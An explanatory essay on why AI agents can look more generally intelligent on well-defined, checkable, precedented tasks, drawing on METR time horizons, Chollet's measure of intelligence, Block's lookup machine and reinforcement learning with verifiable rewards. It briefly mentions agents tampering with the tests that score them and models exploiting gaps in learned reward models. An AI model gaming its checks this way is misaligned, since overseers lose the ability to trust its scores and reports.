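# Why AI agents can look more generally intelligent than they are on well-defined, checkable problems

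## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. By November 2026, agents had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a leading model, lists help with long-open problems among the model's achievements. That same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

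One explanation for the contrast is that the tasks differ. A conjecture has a precise statement, a computer can check a finished proof of it, and mathematicians have usually published a lot of related work. An agent planning a research project has these advantages only in part, if at all. If each advantage helps an agent succeed without relying on general problem-solving ability, an agent that proves a famous theorem may look more generally intelligent than it is.

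### Language models, agents and their training

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers set the adjustable numbers in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the fragment that really came next more probable. A network that gets good at predicting mathematical papers and computer code has learned much of what they contain.

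On its own, such a model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to it, and repeats this until the model submits a result.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, typically many times. An automatic checker, such as a software test suite, an answer key or a proof-checking program, accepts or rejects each result, and training makes the steps that led to accepted results more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing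 a research direction. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on why models struggle with original research, this has become the standard explanation for models' uneven abilities.

### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's attempts. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what usually happens to benchmarks in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly at first, then developers improve them until their scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 then means comparing scores on different tests.

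METR's time horizon puts models of different years on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed people with relevant expertise on them, and had models attempt them too. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a slow program for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics processors takes eight hours. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

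$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled human needs for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half. That value $h$ is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans ten hours, not to how long the agent runs. It also does not guarantee reliability on shorter tasks, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were roughly a fifth as long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30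 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In March 2025 the leading models had horizons of around 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. The rest of the argument depends on how far the gains on automatically scored tasks carry over to work that calls for judgment.

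### Three properties that people run together

Discussions of AI progress often conflate three properties of a task. A task is well-defined when its statement precisely specifies the goal and the permitted moves. It is checkable (often called "verifiable") when a checker can judge a proposed answer right or wrong quickly, reliably and with little effort. It has precedent when published work contains the answer, a close match to the answer, or the method that solves the task.

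The classic account of well-defined problems, under the name "well structured", comes from Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI research, and he listed six marks of such a problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between in a "problem space", a sort of map of possible positions.
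3. The same map shows the moves from each position to the next, both the legal ones and any others the solver might consider.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem also fits on some such map.
5. Where solving the problem means acting on the world, the map reflects the laws of nature accurately.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The first and last items on Simon's list together come close to checkability, so the list combines two of the three properties. His chess example shows why it helps to separate them. The best move in a chess position is well-defined in principle, but in most positions, confirming that a move is the best would require searching more continuations than any computer can. Chess programs instead maximise an approximate score, and Simon pointed out that the move with the highest score can be far from the one that wins.

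A task can also be checkable without being well-defined. In one of METR's tasks, the agent must write a script that converts data from one format to another. The agent isn't given the full conversion rules and has to infer them from example files, but an automatic scorer can still check whether the script is right.

Precedent varies independently of both. Simon counted designing a house as ill structured, provided the architect doesn't begin with a standard design. A standard design saves the architect most of the work, but it doesn't make the client's wishes more precise or supply a test of a good house. Precedent also comes in degrees. In the AXRP interview, Rein mentions a task built on a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that reduces any file to a short code. The agent must find two inputs with the same code, and a computer can check a candidate pair at once. Researchers have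 published work on attacking the original algorithm, but the agent still has to work out which attack applies and how to adapt it.

Simon argued that the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems is vague, and he saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of process to cross it. In his account, most problems start out ill structured and become well structured as someone prepares them for a solver. He granted that much of the effort goes into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the resulting problem. An agent that receives a finished conjecture therefore starts with part of the work already done.

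He also thought the criteria depend on the solver, because how much computation is practicable varies from one solver to another. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes a similar point about checking, that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of the abilities of current models as because of the task itself. If so, the set of checkable tasks will grow as models improve, and any boundary drawn in 2026 is provisional.

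### Checkable against precedented

Crossing checkability with precedent gives four kinds of task.

| | Much precedent | Little precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick check** | Porting a documented program to another language | Proving an open conjecture |
| **No quick check** | Drafting a common contract | Choosing a research direction |

When an agent ports a program, the old version contains the answer in another form, and running both versions on the same inputs shows whether they agree. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites the week-long migration of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust.

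An open conjecture has no published proof to copy, but a proof-checking program can confirm every step of a new one. The conjecture may not fully belong in the right-hand column, because its proof may combine published methods, and precedent as defined here includes methods. Its place in the grid can therefore depend on the proof that someone eventually finds.

Contracts, by contrast, offer plenty of examples but are hard to check. Anyone drafting a lease can consult thousands of published ones, but a lawyer has to judge whether the clauses serve the client, and occasionally a court does so years later. Choosing a research direction is hard on both counts, with few examples to consult and evidence of a good choice that arrives only after months or years, mixed up with luck.

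Popular comparisons tend to be between porting programs and choosing research directions. Those tasks differ in both the availability of quick checks and the amount of precedent, so a gap in performance cannot show which matters. Comparing conjectures with contracts is more informative. If agents' success depends mostly on quick checks, they should come closer to skilled people on conjectures than on contracts. If it depends mostly on precedent, the order should reverse. Skilled people are the baseline because they also benefit from test suites and old contracts. Strong general problem-solving means the ability to reach good answers on unfamiliar kinds of problem with little task-specific experience. An agent with this ability need not find the four tasks equally easy, but it should not depend on checks and precedent much more heavily than a competent person does.

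### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A quick check raises an agent's success on a task without requiring general problem-solving.
2. So does precedent.
3. The tasks for which people praise agents mostly have a quick check, precedent or both.
4. So success on those tasks overstates how well agents do on other tasks.

Conclusion (4) does not strictly follow, because an agent that could have succeeded without general ability may still have it. Its success is only weaker evidence of that ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general problem-solver succeeds at some hard task 90% of the time and a narrow system 10% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the system is general by nine. If a quick check and a rich literature raise the narrow system's rate to 60%, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Conclusion (4) is a stronger claim, that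 agents actually do worse on other kinds of problems, and only measurements on those problems can support it.

Premise (3) gets some support from how people build tests, because part of the agents' record reflects what testers know how to score. Every task in METR's 2025 suite had an automatic scorer, and Rein told AXRP that the focus on software was partly because code is much easier to score than, say, creative fiction. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) likewise write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

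Others make similar arguments. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, focuses on software engineering tasks that are easy to verify with few resources and need few new ideas. It forecast a 50% time horizon of years to decades on these tasks by the end of 2026, and a 90% horizon more like hours or days.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses numbers to defend a version of the conclusion. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with checks or precedent, because the choice of whose hours to count can also change a horizon a great deal. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code base's own maintainers to fix the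 same issues.

The argument is narrower than some of its popular versions. It does not depend on the successes being fake or on agents cheating. A proof that passes a sound checker is valid however the agent arrived at it, and a ported program that works is also a real success. Agents do sometimes cheat, for instance by tampering with the tests that score them, but the argument would hold even if they never did.

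The claim also doesn't mean that the models are weak. In the Redwood Research post, the author nearly doubles their probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which Mollick means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick still finds areas where the models fall well behind people.

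### What would refute it

Premise (1), about quick checks, would be wrong if agents did just as well after researchers removed the checker from both training and the task itself. It could also be wrong because of transfer, which is when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, as sometimes happens. If practice on checkable tasks improved agents' performance on unfamiliar and uncheckable ones to the same degree, quick checks would help produce general ability rather than just making agents look more general. Rein leans somewhat toward this possibility. He considers it a legitimate worry that METR's tasks overstate ability because developers concentrate on the same domains, but he thinks that if the developers' methods are general, extending them to other work might be relatively easy.

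The claim about precedent is the easiest to test in principle. The test requires pairs of problems that are equally hard for people, where one problem has published work on it and the other has none. If agents solved both kinds equally often, that would refute the claim.

Premise (3) is hard to test. Mathematicians can in principle put any proof into a form that a program can check, and nearly every benchmark has a scorer, so a defender could explain away each new success by pointing to the check. Evidence against the premise would be repeated, well-earned praise for open-ended work, meaning work that people must judge because no quick check settles its quality. Some examples already exist. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for something impressive to show readers, and credited the video it made in one attempt with creativity, playfulness and judgment. This is one reviewer's opinion of one video, but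 it is the relevant kind of praise.

The conclusion would be false if agents came as close to skilled people on open-ended, unfamiliar work as they do on checkable, familiar work. A steady lag would differ from a ceiling, where agents stop improving, and the early evidence looked more like a lag. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. However, the study covered only models from 2025 and earlier, and even the messy tasks had automatic scorers.

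## Retrieval and general problem-solving

An agent can reach a correct answer by remembering it, adapting the solution to a similar problem, or working it out almost from scratch, and all three earn the same score. We therefore need a notion of generality based on more than the number of successes to judge whether quick checks and precedent make agents look more general than they are.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

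*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it then had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Intelligence produces skill, but developers can also produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet's example is a program that stores situations from a video game together with good moves, and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the program plays well but has learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

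OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice games. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

To make the definition exact, Chollet borrows a measure of information from computer science. Write $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s \mid r)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when it gets $r$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does a task to the required standard. Three quantities then describe a learner's situation:

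- Priors, $P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L)}{H(S)}$, where $L$ is the learner before training. This is the share of the solution that the learner starts with.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant information that training supplies, as a share of $H(S)$. It counts only what is new to the learner at each step.
- Generalization difficulty, $G = \frac{H(S \mid R, L)}{H(S)}$, where $R$ is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. This is the share of the solution still missing when one has both $R$ and the untrained learner.

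The intelligence of the learner over a range of tasks is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\, w_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

$T$ runs over the tasks, $\theta_T$ is the skill required, and $w_T$ is how much the evaluator values that skill. $C$ runs over the courses of training that bring the learner to the required skill, and $p_C$ is the probability of each, so a learner that reaches it only some of the time scores lower. In simplified form, the measure is skill times difficulty, divided by everything the learner was given.

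Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a job, but it still shows what a test score leaves out. Suppose two learners, Ana and Ben, both get 18 out of 20 on a test of a new kind of number puzzle. Ana had seen three worked examples, while Ben started with a library of puzzle-solving routines and had practised on 50,000 puzzles from the generator that produced the test. If Ana's priors are 0.1, her experience 0.3 and her generalization difficulty 0.6, and Ben's figures are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the fraction in the formula is 1.5 for Ana and about 0.05 for Ben. By this measure, she is nearly thirty times as intelligent as Ben on this task. If the examiner changed the rules of the puzzle, Ana would probably need a few more examples and Ben might need thousands.

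It is hard to determine how much relevant experience a language model had before it attempted a task. A model that picks up a new puzzle from three examples in its instructions may also be drawing on its pretraining, so it can look like a more efficient learner than it is. Chollet's measure puts pretraining in the denominator, but only to the extent that it is relevant to the task, so knowing a lot about French history barely counts against a model that solves a geometry problem.

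Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet also agreed that skill is the right thing to measure when the only goal is to perform the task.

He also sorted systems by how far they can go beyond what they have met:

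- No generalization: a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game never faces anything new.
- Local generalization: a classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can label new photographs of cats and dogs.
- Broad generalization: a household robot can walk into a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee.
- Extreme generalization: a system can take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

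In 2019 Chollet put only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, in the last group, and thought that the neural networks of the time managed only local generalization. His definition does not depend on that judgment, which is now old. He added that what the developers have seen also matters, because if they know the test tasks in advance, they can prepare the system for them. The system's success on "new" tasks then partly reflects the developers' foresight.

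### A scale from recall to invention

Chollet's levels describe what a system can do across many tasks. To describe how a solver reached one particular answer, it helps to ask how much of it came from earlier work.

| How the solver gets the answer | Example | What the solver adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | In which year did the Beinecke Library open? | Nothing |
| Recall of a near match | Add the even numbers from 2 to 200, remembering that 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 | Doubling |
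| Known procedure, new inputs | Find the slope of the line through (3, 7) and (11, 31) | A calculation |
| Combining known methods | Find two inputs that get the same code from a modified version of MD5 | A choice of attacks, and a way to fit them together |
| New method | In the 1730s, decide whether a walk can cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once | A new way of looking at the problem |

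Euler proved that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once. Instead of tracing routes, he counted the bridges that touch each piece of land. A walker who passes through a piece of land uses its bridges in pairs, so only the start and end of the walk can have an odd number. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. Students who know Euler's rule can now solve the puzzle by applying it. How much a problem requires general problem-solving rather than retrieval therefore depends on who is solving it and what they have read.

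Retrieval clearly covers exact recall and near matches. Applying a known procedure is a borderline case, since the solver remembers the method but has to compute the answer. Combining familiar tools can be enough to handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, so general problem-solving does not require inventing methods. But a system with a hundred thousand stored procedures could seem to have very broad abilities without ever combining two of them.

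### A machine that only looks things up

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a hypothetical machine that converses entirely by exact recall. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and record only those in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. If the programmers have made no mistakes, the machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour.

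Block wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it types a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses as well as on its ability to respond sensibly. Chollet's formula also gives the machine no credit for intelligence. It scores zero because it starts with the entire solution, which leaves nothing for it to generalize to.

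A language model can't literally be such a machine, because the list of conversations it would have to store is far too long. Block assumed roughly $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and about a hundred sentences in an hour, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but any real system that converses freely must store something more compact than conversations.

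Block also mentioned a more practical hybrid, which would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. That program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and returning a stock question. The hybrid matches the worry about AI agents more closely. An agent with a large store and some skill at adapting its contents might handle most of what people ask, but fail on problems unlike anything in the store.

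Block didn't think this meant that all machine intelligence is borrowed from the people who built the machine. He argued that if designers give a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed. So knowing that a language model learned from human writing isn't enough to tell whether its intelligence is its own, and one has to find out what the model does with that writing.

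Ben-Yami's reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is a real disagreement about an imaginary machine with unlimited tape, but it matters less for systems that people can build. Their stores are finite, so some questions fall outside them, and a tester who finds those questions can learn a good deal without inspecting how the system works.

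### What chess masters remember

Human experts can clearly think, yet much of their skill turns out to be memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a chess position to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed around 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

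Chase and Simon's explanation was that everyone can hold only a few items in mind for a few seconds, but a master's items are larger. A master sees a familiar group of four or five pieces and remembers it as one "chunk", while a beginner sees separate pieces. Similar patterns seem to guide play. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but consider better ones.

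The chess master drew on a stock of small patterns that recur even in unfamiliar games, not simply on memory of whole games. In a follow-up with nine new positions, the master recognized four, each within a second, but placed pieces almost as accurately in the other five (79% correct) as in those four (83%). This is closer to recalling close matches than to exact recall.

Later evidence showed that stronger players also recall random boards slightly better. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random positions better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had three players. Players rated 400 points higher recall about five more pieces from real positions and about one more from random ones.

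So heavy use of precedent does not show that a solver lacks general ability. The amount of practice is better evidence. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that reaching a high level of expertise takes 10,000 hours, or about ten years of intense study. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice come to almost 400 million hours. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but the denominator in Chollet's formula is meant to capture a gap that large.

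Chess also shows how little a skill can transfer to other abilities. According to Gobet and Simon, the few studies that had tested chess players on general mental abilities found no advantage over other people and no correlation with playing strength. This seems to conflict with Chollet's remark that one can safely assume a strong human player is intelligent. Both can be true if learning chess at all takes a general ability that nearly everyone has, while the differences between players come mostly from practice.

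### Which documents shape a model's answers

Researchers have to trace the influence of a language model's training data to learn what it drew on, whereas they can ask a chess master what looked familiar. The direct way would be to delete a document, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how each document changes the model's parameters during training, and how that change affects the probability of a given answer.

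They ranked 5 million pretraining documents in this way for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion adjustable numbers. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones on two-step arithmetic, slopes or linear equations. For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

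The documents that influenced the mathematical answers very often explained how to get them. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula. For the smaller model, this was true of 16 of the 20 questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, as expected if the model had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap, with each answer depending on its own documents.

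Ruis and colleagues thought it unlikely that the worked answers were simply missing from their sample, although its five million documents are a small part of the models' training data. They searched part of the sample and found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked among the most influential. The models were trained on these answers but apparently made little use of them. As Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence is not conclusive, and it doesn't rule out that models sometimes reproduce memorized test answers.

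This is good evidence that models do more than recite, but it places their answers only at the level of "known procedure, new inputs". The study used questions that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, and documents that helped with one type of problem mostly did not help with another. It also considered only pretraining, so it cannot show what reinforcement learning adds. A document that explains a method is also precedent, so on these findings the models still depend on published work, but for methods rather than answers.

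A later study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), trained small models on data generated by simple algorithms and found that particular types of data improved particular reasoning skills. This fits the idea that models learn procedures from what they read, and it also suggests that the benefit can be quite specific. However, the study did not repeat the tracing experiment, and neither study covers anything like the agents of 2026.

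### Why a hard feat looks like general ability

Most people expect someone who proves a difficult theorem to be good at other intellectual work too, and they have good reason to. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Across many sets of tests since then, a single common factor has typically accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores between people.

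If scores on two tests are correlated, we can use one to predict the other. For example, if the correlation is 0.5, we would expect someone who scores three standard deviations above average on one test to score about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the other (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). A more difficult feat therefore leads us to expect better performance on other correlated tasks.

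Chollet points to a second reason, which concerns how skills are acquired. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have acquired the skill in another way, in which case its playing well is not evidence of a general ability. The software developer Alex Gaynor gives an everyday example in *Generality*. A language model wrote a flawless web-page music player, but a few days later the same model failed badly at changing a library in the programming language Rust. This is only an anecdote, but such a gap would be surprising in a human programmer.

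However, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If models' skills were unrelated, the figure for different categories should be much lower. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks the scores down statistically and finds one large component that raises nearly all of them together. A much weaker second component separates out models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. The rest looks like noise. Epoch has built an index on this basis, which gives each model a single number.

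The large component doesn't by itself show that models have general intelligence, because a correlation between two tests describes how models differ from one another, not whether any one model is equally good at both. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90% on mathematics and 5, 10 and 15% on judging research proposals. The scores are perfectly correlated, but even the best model is poor at judging research. We can tell this only by comparing each score with what skilled people achieve.

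The component may also come from comparing models of different ages rather than from a shared ability. Epoch AI itself notes that comparing models over a long period raises the correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Newer models usually have more data and better training, which raises all their scores at once. People who take a battery of mental tests don't differ in that way.

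Because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, a factor common to their scores is general only across tasks of that kind. Chollet makes a similar point about physical fitness. Scores in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would all correlate, and one could call the common factor fitness, but no amount of it would prepare anyone for the surface of Venus. An agent's good results on 17 benchmarks support a prediction about its performance on an eighteenth of the same sort, but they are much weaker grounds for predicting how well it would choose a research direction.

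### Is all problem-solving recombination?

Perhaps people, too, solve problems only by combining what is already known. Euler's solution to the Königsberg bridge problem needed only counting and the difference between odd and even numbers. New proofs rest on old lemmas, and chess masters see new positions as arrangements of familiar groups of pieces. If so, recombining known parts hardly counts against an agent.

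Much of this is right. "New method" may be just a name for combinations that surprise people, and the scale has no sharp line near the top. The scale is still useful without one, because it orders problems by how much of the answer the solver already has, and that order predicts where performance falls. Chase and Simon's chess master recalled about 16 pieces when the position had familiar patterns and about two when it didn't. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) found that language models' moves also get worse as positions become less like those in published games.

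Skilled people are again the baseline, since they also do worse on unfamiliar problems. The more general a solver is, the less its performance drops compared with theirs, and the less practice it needs to recover. Chollet designed his benchmark, whose later versions include ARC-AGI-3, around puzzles that neither the solver nor its developers could have prepared for.

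## Why a quick check makes a task easier for AI

A quick check helps an AI system both in training and while it works. In training, developers can give a model as much practice as their computing budget allows, because nobody has to mark the answers. While working on a task, an agent can check each attempt, discard the failures and try again. Neither requires the system to be good at unfamiliar problems. Similarly, anyone can open a four-digit combination lock by trying all 10,000 combinations, because the lock shows whether each one is right.

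### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei gave this idea a name in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
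2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem, not just to sort them into right and wrong.

Checking a sudoku solution takes seconds, but finding it takes much longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

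People can also make a task easier to check by working on it in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets a marker grade code without reading it. This work resembles the preparation that Simon described for ill structured problems. The agent's score does not show how much of it people had to do.

As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Nobody has measured anything that would justify the word "proportional". The law is more convincing as a description of a mechanism in which fast, accurate feedback lets training make many small improvements.

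Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (it can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Trained networks can therefore automate tasks that someone can verify, whereas ordinary software automates tasks that a programmer can specify. On tasks that don't meet these conditions, a model has to imitate people or generalize from other tasks, and Karpathy expects slower progress there.

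Wei's list doesn't include resetting, which means being able to start a task over. It may be easy to tell whether an operation succeeded, but a surgeon can't start it again on the same patient. Karpathy's examples of rapid progress include getting people to spend more time watching videos. That task meets all three of his conditions, although viewing time is a poor measure of whether the videos were worth watching.

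### Who holds the checker

A task can be checkable for one party and not for another. Developers who train a model on competition mathematics have the answers, but the model has no answer key when a user brings it a new problem. An agent that writes a formal proof can run the proof-checking program itself, any number of times. In a forecasting contest, only the evaluator can check the forecasts, and only after the events have happened.

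*rethinking verifiability* contrasts two of these arrangements. Google's AlphaEvolve can use a problem's checker while it searches for solutions to that problem. RLVR uses answers that are available only in training, and aims to produce a model that can solve new problems without them. The distinction matters for generality because a model that succeeds without a checker must have learned something in training that applies to new problems, while an agent with a checker may have succeeded just by guessing repeatedly.

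Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on easily checked software tasks, suspects that the agent's access to a check matters most. He finds that performance falls a long way when the agent can't easily check its own work, and that the further drop when the trainer can't check it either is much smaller. This is his impression from working with the models, not the result of a controlled comparison.

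### The training loop

RLVR repeats a short cycle:

1. The training program picks a batch of problems that come with an answer key or a set of tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. Because it picks each fragment of text partly at random, the attempts differ.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program compares each attempt with the others on the same problem.
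5. It adjusts the model's numbers so that the text of better-than-average attempts becomes more probable, and the text of worse ones less probable.
6. The adjusted model attempts the next batch.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds of 512 problems with 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. A person marking one attempt a minute would need more than 13 years of full-time work to mark them all.

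For the comparison in step 4, a common method computes an "advantage" for each attempt $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that problem, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two out of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones, so the adjustment applies to the whole text, including any bad steps in an attempt that reached a right answer.

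If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight about 85% of the time. With a chance of one in ten thousand, it will do so more than 99.9% of the time. Practice with a checker therefore works best on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

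Partial credit can get training past this point, which is why the last property on Wei's list matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model never passed all the tests for some families of programming problems, so rewarding only complete success taught it nothing. The experimenters first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding complete success. For about 450 rounds after the switch, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

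When no program can check the answers, developers can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a program is better where one exists, because it costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same score. The second model only approximates people's preferences, and the model being trained can find and exploit the gaps. The guide advises making the task verifiable if at all possible.

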